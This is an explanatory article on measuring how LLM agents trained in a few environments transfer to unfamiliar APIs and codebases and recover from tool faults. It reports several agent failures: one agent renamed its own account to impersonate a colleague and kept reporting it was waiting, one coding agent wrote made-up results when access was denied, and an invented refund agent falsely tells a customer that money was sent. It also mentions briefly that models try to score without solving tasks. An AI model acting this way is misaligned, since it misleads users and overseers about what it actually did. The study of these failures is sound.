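# How agents trained on a few environments fare on unfamiliar APIs and codebases

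## Agents, environments and what changes between them

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop with other software. The model writes a request to use a tool, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. Companies use such agents to serve customers, update business records and repair code. Developers often train the model further for this work in a few practice systems, then use the agent in many others. When skills learned in the practice systems carry over to the others, researchers call it transfer, or generalisation. Transfer is often incomplete, and the details that make an agent fail in a new system can look minor to a person.

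### A refund agent and a coding agent

Suppose a developer has trained an agent to handle refunds for a shoe shop. The agent works through the shop's API (application programming interface), the set of calls that other programs can make to the shop's software. One call, `create_refund`, takes a payment number and sends the money back. If the number is wrong, or the shop has already refunded the payment, the call returns an error message. After thousands of practice conversations, the agent reliably finds the payment, calls `create_refund` and tells the customer.

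A furniture shop then adopts the agent. The shop's API has no `create_refund`. The equivalent call is `open_return`, which works only for eligible items, so the agent has to check eligibility first with `list_returnable_items`. A failed call returns an empty reply. When a customer asks for a refund on a chair, the agent skips the eligibility check, which the shoe shop never required, calls `open_return` and gets an empty reply. At the shoe shop, the absence of an error message meant that the refund had gone through, so the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, although no refund has been issued.

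Both shops are invented, but real APIs share their features. Stripe, a payment company, documents a single refund request in *Create a refund*. The request names the charge and raises an error if nothing remains to refund. In *ReturnableFulfillment*, the e-commerce company Shopify directs developers to look up which delivered items are eligible before they create a return. Real APIs can also return uninformative replies. According to Salesforce's *Status Codes and Error Responses*, one Salesforce API returns "200 OK", the standard web code for success, even when the record number in the request is invalid, while another can return an error for a missing record. According to Shopify's *GraphQL Admin API reference*, a program that tries to change a record gets the details of a failure only if it requested the `userErrors` field.

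A coding agent can run into the same trouble. Suppose it trained in a Python repository (a project's folder of code and tests) with a flat layout, where the code sits at the top level. The agent edits a file, runs the tests from the top folder and immediately gets a result for the edited code, because Python searches the current folder first. Its next repository keeps the code in a subfolder named `src`. The Python Packaging User Guide's *src layout vs flat layout* explains that this arrangement requires an installation step before the code will run. The project may also have its own way of running tests. For example, Django, a widely used web framework, has developers run a script called `runtests.py` and point it to a settings file, as described in its *Unit tests* documentation. The agent's usual test command may simply crash, which at least makes the problem visible. If an older installed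 copy of the project is present, the command may test that copy instead, and the output will look normal even though the agent's edit had no effect on it.

### Environment, interface, harness, trajectory, policy

An environment is the system an agent acts in, including its tasks, tools, states and replies. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated retailer, much like the shoe shop, with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read or change the database only through 15 different calls. A written document gives the retailer's rules, for instance that customers can exchange an order only after delivery. The calls enforce some restrictions. For example, a payment number from outside the customer's profile produces the reply "Error: payment not found". Other restrictions appear only in the document, so an agent can break them without being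 stopped. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, a grader, the program that scores the attempt, compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. The attempt scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

For a coding agent, the environment is typically a repository frozen at one version, plus an operating system and tools, and the grader runs the project's tests. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that some people count every container with one task in it as an environment, while others use the word for a collection of many tasks. A training set of a thousand coding environments may therefore be a thousand bugs in a handful of similar projects, so judging a claim about variety requires knowing how the environments were counted.

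The interface is the set of names, formats and descriptions through which the agent calls tools and reads their output. It can change while the environment behind it stays the same. For example, if the shoe shop renames `create_refund` to `issue_credit`, its orders, customers and rules don't change.

The harness is the program between the model and the environment. It supplies the model's prompt, tools and history, and controls when the run ends. Many people call it a scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but it also records a broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader use is more practical for discussing transfer, since a change to any part of that program can change what the agent does. An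 evaluation harness is separate software that runs a whole set of tests and collects the scores.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the task, then each action and each observation (the reply to an action) in order. The outcome is the state in which the attempt leaves the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent whose last message says a flight is reserved. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the furniture shop example, the customer's trajectory ends well even though nothing happened in the environment.

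The agent's policy is its rule of behaviour, and it has a precise form. Before its first action the agent has only the request to go on. Each step then adds a pair, an action and the observation that answered it, so the history at step t, written h_t, consists of the request and the t − 1 pairs so far. If a_t stands for the action at step t, the policy π(a_t | h_t) gives the probability of each possible next action after that history. Training changes the model's weights and so changes the policy. But the policy also depends on the harness, which decides how much of the history reaches the model and in what form. (Yao and colleagues use "policy" for the retailer's rule document, a different thing.)

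### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce recorded actions. A developer collects trajectories that solved their tasks, from people, a stronger model or earlier attempts by the same model. Software splits each trajectory into pairs of a history h and the action a that followed it, then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable by minimising the average of −log π(a | h) over all the pairs. One good trajectory per task is enough to learn from. SFT's weakness is that it covers only the histories in the recordings, so if every recording comes from a smooth refund at the shoe shop, no training pair shows what to do after an empty reply.

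Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts. The agent tries a task, a grader scores the result, and an update makes the actions of high-scoring attempts more probable. For this the method needs a standard of comparison, because a score of 1 means little on a task that the agent always solves. Older methods train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, replaces that second model with a group average. The agent makes G attempts at the same task, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of attempt i is

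$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving a probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. The updated model then makes fresh attempts, and the cycle repeats.

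If an agent attempts one refund eight times and succeeds four times, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If it succeeds only once, that success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes on hard tasks and rare failures on easy ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this side effect among the method's biases. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

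In *DeepSeekMath*, an attempt is one written answer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to whole trajectories and gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage. A pointless extra lookup in a successful refund therefore earns as much credit as the refund call, and a sensible eligibility check in a failed attempt is penalised along with everything else. Unlike SFT on clean recordings, RL exposes the agent to the consequences of its own mistakes, but only to mistakes made in the training environment and that environment's replies. An agent that reads the description of `create_refund` and one that has merely memorised the name earn the same reward at the shoe shop, so the formula does not favour reading the description, which is the habit that would help at the furniture shop.

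RL also needs environments that allow many attempts at each task and score them automatically. Liu and colleagues note that simulators are costly to build and, for companies' private systems, sometimes infeasible. Barber and Denain heard figures of around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack and mostly $200 to $2,000 for a single task. One founder told them that a grader takes "many many iterations" before it withstands models' attempts to score without solving the task.

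### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it encounters later. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the shifts facing tool-using agents into changes in the requests, the available actions and the observations, and test each separately in a sandbox. All three can also change at once.

| What changes | Refund agent | Coding agent |
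|---|---|---|
| Requests | The customer complains about "the wobbly thing" and gives no order number | The bug report describes a symptom and names no file |
| Available actions | `open_return` replaces `create_refund` and depends on an eligibility check | Tests run through the project's own script, after an installation |
| Observations | A failed call returns an empty reply | Test results come from an old installed copy |
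| All three | The agent moves to a clinic and books appointments | The agent moves to a project in another programming language |

The available actions can change to different degrees. A shop can rename a call without changing its function. It can also change the function but keep the name, so that `create_refund` now issues store credit. This may be more dangerous than renaming, because an agent that follows its old habit still makes a valid call. Or the shop can reorganise the calls by merging two into one, splitting one in two or reversing the order in which they depend on each other. The furniture shop has both a new call name and a new order of steps.

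The hard part of interpreting observations is distinguishing an agent's mistake from a request that can't be fulfilled. An empty reply from `open_return` may mean that the agent skipped a step and should go back, or that the return period has ended and the agent should refuse the return or transfer the customer to a human. The agent has to make other calls to find out which, because the reply is the same in both cases.

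The fourth kind of shift, as Lv and colleagues define it, changes the surface completely but keeps the underlying structure of the problem. Booking an appointment at a clinic still means searching, choosing and confirming, so an agent that learned this pattern in a general form may be able to reuse it. If no such structure survives, there is little reason to expect the training to transfer, and a poor score is weaker evidence about the training method.

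The division has gaps. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the component of the RL problem that changes, with separate categories for the starting state and the reward. The furniture shop's records may contain many half-refunded orders when the agent starts work, or its manager may count store credit as the correct result for a late return. In either case, the refund agent can do the wrong thing even when the requests, calls and replies are familiar. Shifts can also occur without a move to a new shop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists "tool API drift", the gradual change of an external interface, among the main sources of shift for agents. Stripe and Shopify both label their API versions by date, so an agent that stays with one shop can, a year later, face calls it never trained on.

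### Three distances between training and test

The kind of shift describes what differs between training and test. We also need to know how far the test is from the training, and we distinguish three cases.

The case closest to training is a new task in a known environment, such as another customer with another order at the shoe shop, under the same calls and rules. The next is a known environment with a changed interface, where the shoe shop keeps its records and rules and only the names, formats or descriptions of its calls differ. The farthest is a new environment with its own records, rules, calls and replies. For the coding agent, these cases are a new bug in a familiar repository, the same repository with different editing tools, and an unfamiliar repository.

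Liu and colleagues define the two ends formally. For new tasks, they split each environment's tasks into training and test sets that don't overlap. For new environments, they split the environments themselves, so the agent never trains on a test environment. The labels "in-domain" and "cross-domain" are looser. The same paper gives shopping on Amazon and then on eBay as an example of in-domain generalisation, and shopping followed by mathematical problem solving as an example of cross-domain generalisation. By that example, the move from shoes to furniture is in-domain, although the agent meets new records, rules and calls. "In-domain" results from two papers may therefore come from quite different tests.

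Testing at the middle distance isolates one possible cause of failure. When the refund agent fails at the furniture shop, the cause could be one or more of the new call name, the extra step and the empty replies. If it also fails at the shoe shop, where only the names differ, the new names alone are enough to make it fail.

### Why one wrong action matters more for an agent

A classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, also becomes less accurate when its inputs change. But mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next, so each mistake results in only one wrong label.

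An agent's actions help determine its later inputs, which breaks the standard assumption in statistical learning that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how this affects systems that learn by copying an expert. One mistake can put the system in a situation that the expert never entered and the training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow faster than the length of the task.

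*About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, a developer guide from the website-building company Wix, describes a merchant who means to refund one $25 item from a $100 order but accidentally sends the request twice and refunds $50. If the refund agent did this after an unclear reply, the order would have a different balance, every later lookup would return that balance, and the agent would have to correct an overpayment, which it may never have been trained to do. Even an action that changes no record affects later steps, because the call and its reply enter the history that the policy uses to choose every later action. One misread empty reply can therefore cause errors in a dozen later steps that the agent would otherwise have taken correctly.

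The loop also lets an agent check its work, which the photo sorter cannot do. After the empty reply from `open_return`, the agent can look up the order, find no refund on it and go back to the eligibility step. Some interfaces help with this, such as Wix's refund call, which accepts an optional figure for the amount already refunded. If the figure does not match the shop's records, the call returns an error, which stops an agent from unknowingly repeating a refund. An agent benefits only if it fills in that field, and one trained on an API without such a field has had no practice in doing so.

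## Setting up a test of transfer and recovery

A test of transfer compares a model before and after training, both in the environments where it trained and in others. If the refund agent's developer only counted the agent's successes in a copy of the furniture shop, the count would show very little about transfer.

### The untrained model as baseline

Suppose the refund agent completes 60% of the furniture shop's tasks. Its training at the shoe shop helped if the model completed 45% before that training, but did harm if it completed 70%. The untrained model therefore has to attempt the same tasks, under the same harness and step limit. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using two Qwen2.5 models in five text environments, including a simulated web shop and a Minecraft crafting game.

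Results from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo, are hard to interpret without the untrained model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) explains that the harder of AppWorld's two test sets requires calls to Amazon or Gmail, which the training tasks never use. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B model on AppWorld with GRPO. The trained model solved 70.8% of the 168 tasks that need only familiar apps and 61.2% of the 417 that need an unfamiliar one, a gap of almost 10 points. GPT-4o, an older model used off the shelf, had a wider gap, solving about 49% of the easier set and 30% of the harder one. The harder set is therefore probably harder for models in general, and only the untrained Qwen model's scores on both sets could separate that difficulty from a lack of transfer.

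A baseline near zero causes a different problem, because a model that solves nothing cannot get worse. Liu and colleagues found that their Llama model almost never succeeded in two of their four environments, so they gave it some preliminary training and measured all later changes from there. In such a study, "untrained" means the model after this preliminary training but before the training being tested.

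### What to hold out

Suppose the developer has 1,000 refund tasks from five shops, 200 from each, and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Every shop contributes about 160 tasks to training and 40 to the test. An agent that has memorised each shop's call names and order of steps might score 90%. If the developer instead trains on four shops and tests on the remaining one, the same method might score 40%. The 90% estimates how well the agent handles new customers at the shops it trained on, but not how well it would do at a sixth shop.

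Standard benchmarks often use the easier kind of split. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, holds out tasks from 6 task types seen in training, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, holds out tasks from 10 topics seen in training. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls these test sets "still close to the training distribution" and holds out whole groups of tasks instead. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) reports separate results for new goals within a familiar task and for new tasks. In WorkArena, one of its benchmarks, even the new tasks use the same business software, ServiceNow.

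Splitting by repository is stricter, but a mixed split can still blur the result. SWE-Proof, a set of tasks in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), puts five repositories entirely in training and six entirely in the test, and divides the largest, a web framework, between the two. That framework supplies 47 of the 109 held-out code-writing tasks, so 43% of the "held-out" score concerns a project the model trained on. Reporting the two groups separately fixes this. Related tasks also need to stay on the same side of the split. For another dataset, the same paper assigns programs to training or test by their content, which keeps tasks built on the same program together.

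*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the phone app. "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" is the same task in any clock app, and for each app a small program checks whether an enabled alarm exists at that time. The researchers kept a task in a given app only if a person could complete it with the taps and swipes available to the agent. Eleven agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps, which come from the public benchmark AndroidWorld, and on 27.3% in new apps. Across all 13 agents tested, success fell almost equally on tasks written for the study and tasks taken from AndroidWorld (13.8 and 13.3 percentage points), so memorised tasks are unlikely to be the main cause. The original apps may still be easier to operate.

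For a transaction API, the equivalent is the shoe shop with renamed calls. Holding out a whole environment tests everything at once. Xi and colleagues did this by training in one of their five environments and testing in the other four.

### Repeated attempts

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks can give noticeably different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two sampling settings ten times. For each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In one task on the Django framework, two such runs produced identical reasoning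 for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more than averages. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense task and 0.10 on another.

Three scores summarise repeated attempts. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at each of N tasks and succeeds c_i times on task i. Then

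$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n},\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the bracketed pair with n above k is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. Pass@1 estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, the chance that all k do. For one coding agent, DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@k suits a coding agent whose failed attempts the project's tests can catch and discard. The refund agent serves each customer once and may move money when it fails, so pass^k is closer to what its owner needs to know.

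These estimates need n to be well above k. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and has a pass^8 of 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials contains no failure. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The formula is right on average over many tasks, but for a single task with ten trials its result can range from 0% to 100%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs 507 business tasks 20 times each, also gives a simpler formula that raises each task's observed success rate to the power k. It would give 17% here and tends to overestimate. Published pass^k scores are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

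### Measures of change, on an invented table

Suppose the developer tests the refund agent on ten tasks per shop, with four attempts at each.

| | Shoe shop (training) | Furniture shop (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model: successful attempts | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Trained model: successful attempts | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Untrained model: rejected calls | 45 of 300 (15%) | 64 of 320 (20%) |
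| Trained model: rejected calls | 12 of 240 (5%) | 84 of 280 (30%) |

Write S₀(e) for the untrained model's success rate in environment e and S₁(e) for the trained model's. Xi and colleagues average the change separately over held-in environments, where the model trained, and held-out ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{|E_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{e\in E_{\text{in}}}\big(S_1(e)-S_0(e)\big),\qquad \Delta_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{|E_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{e\in E_{\text{out}}}\big(S_1(e)-S_0(e)\big)$$

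Here Δ_in is +40 points and Δ_out is −10. Pooling the two shops would show a rise from 45% to 60% and hide the drop. A milder version of this occurs in Xi and colleagues' results. Their smaller model gained 72.6 points in the web shop where it trained and an average of 6.3 points in the four other environments, so its average gain across all five was 19.5 points.

The relative out-of-distribution change divides the total change in held-out environments by the total success rate of a reference model:

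$$R_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_{e\in E_{\text{out}}}\big(S_1(e)-S_0(e)\big)}{\sum_{e\in E_{\text{out}}}S_0(e)}\times 100\%$$

For the furniture shop this is −10/40, or −25%. The choice of reference can change the sign of the result. Liu and colleagues report a 33.4% improvement from adding irrelevant text to a model's observations during training in a web shop, compared with the same training without the added text. Success rates in the three held-out environments sum to 53.1 with the added text and 39.8 without it, but the sum before either training was 54.0. Measured from that starting point, the change is about −2%, so the added text prevented nearly all of the harm from training but produced no net gain.

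The tool error rate is the share of calls that are rejected. Training lowered it from 15% to 5% at the shoe shop but raised it from 20% to 30% at the furniture shop, which suggests that the agent carried over old habits. The rate excludes silent failures, such as the furniture shop's empty replies, unless the developer writes a rule to count them. It also counts every rejected call against the agent, although trying a call is one way to learn how an unfamiliar tool works. Fang and colleagues found that, on AppWorld's unfamiliar apps, an agent trained to match reference sequences of calls made fewer calls than a plain GRPO agent but also completed fewer tasks.

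Suppose the untrained model's 16 successes at the furniture shop are two on each of eight tasks, while the trained model solves three of the ten tasks on all four attempts and never solves the other seven. The untrained model then has a pass@2 of 67% and a pass² of 13%, while the trained model scores 30% on both. Training has lowered the average success rate and the chance that a second try helps. But it has also more than doubled the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds twice in a row, so no single one of the three scores shows the full effect.

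### How certain is the change?

Ten tasks are too few to establish a 10-point drop. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty, using the tested tasks as a stand-in for all possible tasks. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a version for paired comparisons. A program draws tasks at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set. It keeps every attempt by both agents at each drawn task, recomputes the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the furniture shop, the interval runs from about −35 to +20 points, so the developer cannot yet say whether training helped or hurt.

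For a comparison of average scores over repeated runs of a whole benchmark, the usual formula for the number of runs per agent is

$$m\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference to detect and σ the standard deviation between runs. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the typical σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. A single run can be badly misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks after one run, with a lead of 0.300 on one task alone.

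More attempts do not make up for too few environments, since 4,000 attempts at the furniture shop still test only one shop. Results for tasks that share an app tend to rise and fall together, so in one of their comparisons Tran and colleagues resampled whole groups of runs by agent and app. They also gave each app equal weight, which stops an app with many tasks from dominating the average. Training is also random, so a test of one saved version shows how that version behaves but is weak evidence about the training method. Liu and colleagues trained each model three times from different random seeds and averaged the last four saved versions.

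### Five things called recovery

When the refund agent gets an empty reply, it first has to notice that something went wrong. It may then retry the call, which helps if the fault was temporary, or switch tools and look up the order through a different call. If it has already refunded $50 instead of $25, it has to correct the error. If the return period has ended, it should stop and tell the customer. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another, so researchers who report a single recovery score need to state which it covers.

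*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that separates several of them. A program replaces one tool's reply with a prepared fault, which may be explicit, such as an error code, or silent, such as a normal-looking reply with a wrong value. Either kind may be temporary or permanent. The right response to a temporary fault is to retry, and to a permanent one it is to use another tool or, where none exists, to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults, 49% with explicit temporary faults and 27% with explicit permanent ones. It completed about 6% with silent faults, whether temporary or permanent. A prompt that warned of possible failures raised the silent-fault scores to between 25% and 28%, so some of the failures came from the model not checking for faults.

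ToolMaze's recovery rate counts only trajectories in which the agent actually met the fault:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{trajectories that met the fault and recovered}}{\text{trajectories that met the fault}}$$

Without this condition, an agent that happens to avoid the broken tool would get credit for recovering from it.

The gap between noticing an error and repairing it is clearest in long tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never restored the account name. The researchers also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In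 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Because the sample consists only of failed runs, it was unlikely to include successful repairs, so these figures don't measure a recovery rate.

### Who caused the error, how long ago, and how many retries

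Recovering from an injected fault is different from recovering from one's own mistake. ToolMaze's faults come from the tools, whereas most of the errors that Wang and colleagues traced were the agents' own wrong decisions or invented facts, which a model may find harder to question. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment with mathematical and logical problems in which researchers took a wrong statement from the model's own reasoning and presented it word for word as coming from elsewhere, such as a user's message or a tool's reply. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points.

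The age of an error matters because later steps build on it. An explicit tool fault is one step old when the agent reads the error message. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. By then, a correct fix may involve undoing a dozen actions. A recovery test should therefore vary the delay between the error and the agent's chance to respond.

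A larger retry budget can raise an agent's score without any improvement in skill. If each retry has an independent 30% chance of success, an agent recovers 30% of the time with one retry and 83% of the time with five (1 − 0.7⁵). Zhu and colleagues measure the cost of recovery separately to penalise agents that find the answer only after many unnecessary calls.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose each step of a 40-step task has a 5% chance of an error, every error ruins the task, and the steps are independent. The chance of success is

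$$0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$$

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance becomes

$$(1-0.05\times 0.2)^{40}=0.99^{40}\approx 0.67$$

Halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% without any repair would give a success rate of only 36%. To reach 90% at the original error rate, the agent would have to repair about 95% of its errors. Tests of agents meant for long tasks should therefore measure recovery separately.

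Real steps are not independent, so the formula may overestimate or underestimate success. One error can make the next more likely, and old errors are often harder to repair, which makes the formula's figure for success with repair too optimistic. But errors may also cluster in certain tasks, which raises the share of tasks that succeed. If half of the tasks have a 10% error rate per step and the rest have none, the average is still 5%, yet about 51% of tasks succeed without any repair. The calculation also assumes that repairs take no extra steps. It is useful for comparing a reduction in errors with an improvement in repair, but final conclusions should rest on measured success over full tasks.

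### ToolMisuseBench

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, offer a way to test recovery under conditions that a developer can repeat exactly. They released 6,800 tasks, with 5,000 for training, 800 for development and 1,000 for testing. The tasks run in simulators for database records, information retrieval, files and scheduling. Each task comes with a plan for its faults, of which there are five types:

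- a changed interface
- a timeout
- a limit on the rate of calls
- an authorisation failure
- a misleadingly rewritten error message

Reusing a seed reproduces the same fault under the same conditions, so a developer can change one part of an agent and rerun the same episode. Each task also limits the number of steps, calls and retries.

The benchmark's budgeted success score counts a task only if the agent solved it within k calls:

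$$S(k)=\frac{\text{tasks solved with at most }k\text{ calls}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Sigdel and Baral calculate the score for k = 4, 8, 16 and 32. An agent that succeeds only through many retries scores well at k = 32 and poorly at k = 4.

The test used three simple rule-based agents: a plain one, one that repaired faulty arguments, and one that also checked policy. All three solved 25% of tasks at every budget, so extra calls did not help. The plain agent never recovered from a failure, while the two repairing agents had an overall recovery rate of 25% and recovered in about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces. All three agents completed about half of those tasks and none of the tasks with rate limits or authorisation failures. The recovery rate therefore rose from 0 to 25% with no additional completed tasks, which is a good reason to report both recovery and completion rates.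 The repairing agents also broke more rules when the interface had changed.

The same generator produced all three of the benchmark's splits, and only about 56% of the training instructions are unique. A good test score after training on the 5,000 tasks would show that an agent handles new tasks and faults in familiar simulators. To test transfer, a developer would have to keep one of the four simulators out of training, and perhaps one type of fault as well.

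### The same error, delivered differently

Recovery also depends on how the harness presents an error. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three kinds of error that each have a clear correct response. After a temporary failure, the model should repeat the same call. After a faulty argument, it should correct the call, and after a refusal of permission, it should stop and tell the user. They varied where the error appeared, whether the failed call stayed in the history, and whether a sentence of guidance came with the error.

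When the error stayed in the tool's reply without guidance, five of the first six models retried a temporarily failed call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message, the same five almost always acted correctly. Moving the error could make results worse when no retry could fix it. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of such cases when it read the original tool reply. It stopped in 2% when the harness deleted the failed call and attached a note with guidance to the earlier user message, but in 100% when the harness kept the failed call and put the identical note in a new user message. Most other models behaved almost the same with either placement, and the average difference disappears when the two Llama models mainly responsible for it are excluded.

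The researchers built the new message, which had performed better, into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze's explicit faults, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. In a small trial, a coding agent needed data from a service it had no permission to use. With the change, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another, and in the other runs it wrote a result file with made-up contents.

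A recovery rate depends on both the model and the harness. If a developer tests the untrained model in a general harness and the trained model in the harness used for training, they can mistake the effect of different error messages for learned recovery. The developer should run both models in both harnesses.

### Contamination, graders and lasting writes

A model may have seen a held-out environment in an earlier stage of training. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a model in a web shop and then tested them in ALFWorld. One version had already seen ALFWorld trajectories during a preliminary round of SFT, and its success there fell by 22% relative to its starting point. Success fell by 58% for the version without that exposure. Someone who knew only about the web-shop training could mistake the earlier exposure for better transfer. The developer therefore needs to check every stage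 of training for the test's tasks, tools and documentation, including stages run by the company that supplied the model. This is often impossible for public benchmarks, and newly written environments are safer. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote their own small harness so that none of the tested models could have trained with it.

Grader errors distort comparisons. If a grader accepts a share f of failed attempts and rejects a share g of successful ones, the measured change in success is the true change multiplied by (1 − f − g). With f at 5% and g at 10%, a 10-point gain looks like 8.5 points. The distortion is worse when the graders differ between environments. An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time in both shops would score 80% at the shoe shop and 68% at the furniture shop if only the furniture shop's grader wrongly rejected 15% of correct results. Tran and colleagues used programs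 to determine whether a task succeeded and a language model only to label the reasons for failure. They compared the model's labels with 559 human labels. A developer should also read a sample of passes and failures from each environment.

Some failures have nothing to do with the agent's decisions. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs from one collection and found that a model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of them. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Woo and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B pass 82% of fault-free ToolMaze tasks on one program for running models and 24% on another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts system errors as failures, which is sensible for judging a whole product. A transfer test should count them separately, because a parser's failure to read the trained model's calls would look like lost skill. Under a permanent fault,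 a ToolMaze "pass" may mean no more than that the model stopped, so an agent that gives up easily also needs testing on faults it could have overcome.

Writes that cannot be undone make recovery harder for the agent and harder to test. If `create_refund` times out, the shop may have sent the money and lost only the reply, in which case a retry pays the customer twice. The agent should look up the order first, but a test that rewards any prompt retry would teach it to skip that check. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory doesn't help either, because the payment remains and the agent may make it again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

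The grader should therefore compare the whole final database with the expected one, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does, and fail an attempt that adds a duplicate refund even if the customer received the right message. Between attempts, the developer has to reset the database and everything connected to it, including outgoing emails and payment records. Otherwise the second attempt may begin with a half-refunded order, and the k attempts in pass^k would not all test the same task. Developers cannot reset a live shop this way, so they need a simulated shop to repeatedly test an agent that moves money.

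## Checking whether an agent learned the tools or only their names

At the shoe shop, an agent that reads the description of `create_refund` and one that has only memorised the name get the same score. If the call is renamed `issue_credit` and its description stays the same, the first agent should do about as well as before, while the second will keep sending a call that no longer exists. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) call success that depends on memorised names or formats an interface shortcut, and they developed a test to detect it.

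### PIPE: the same tools under new names

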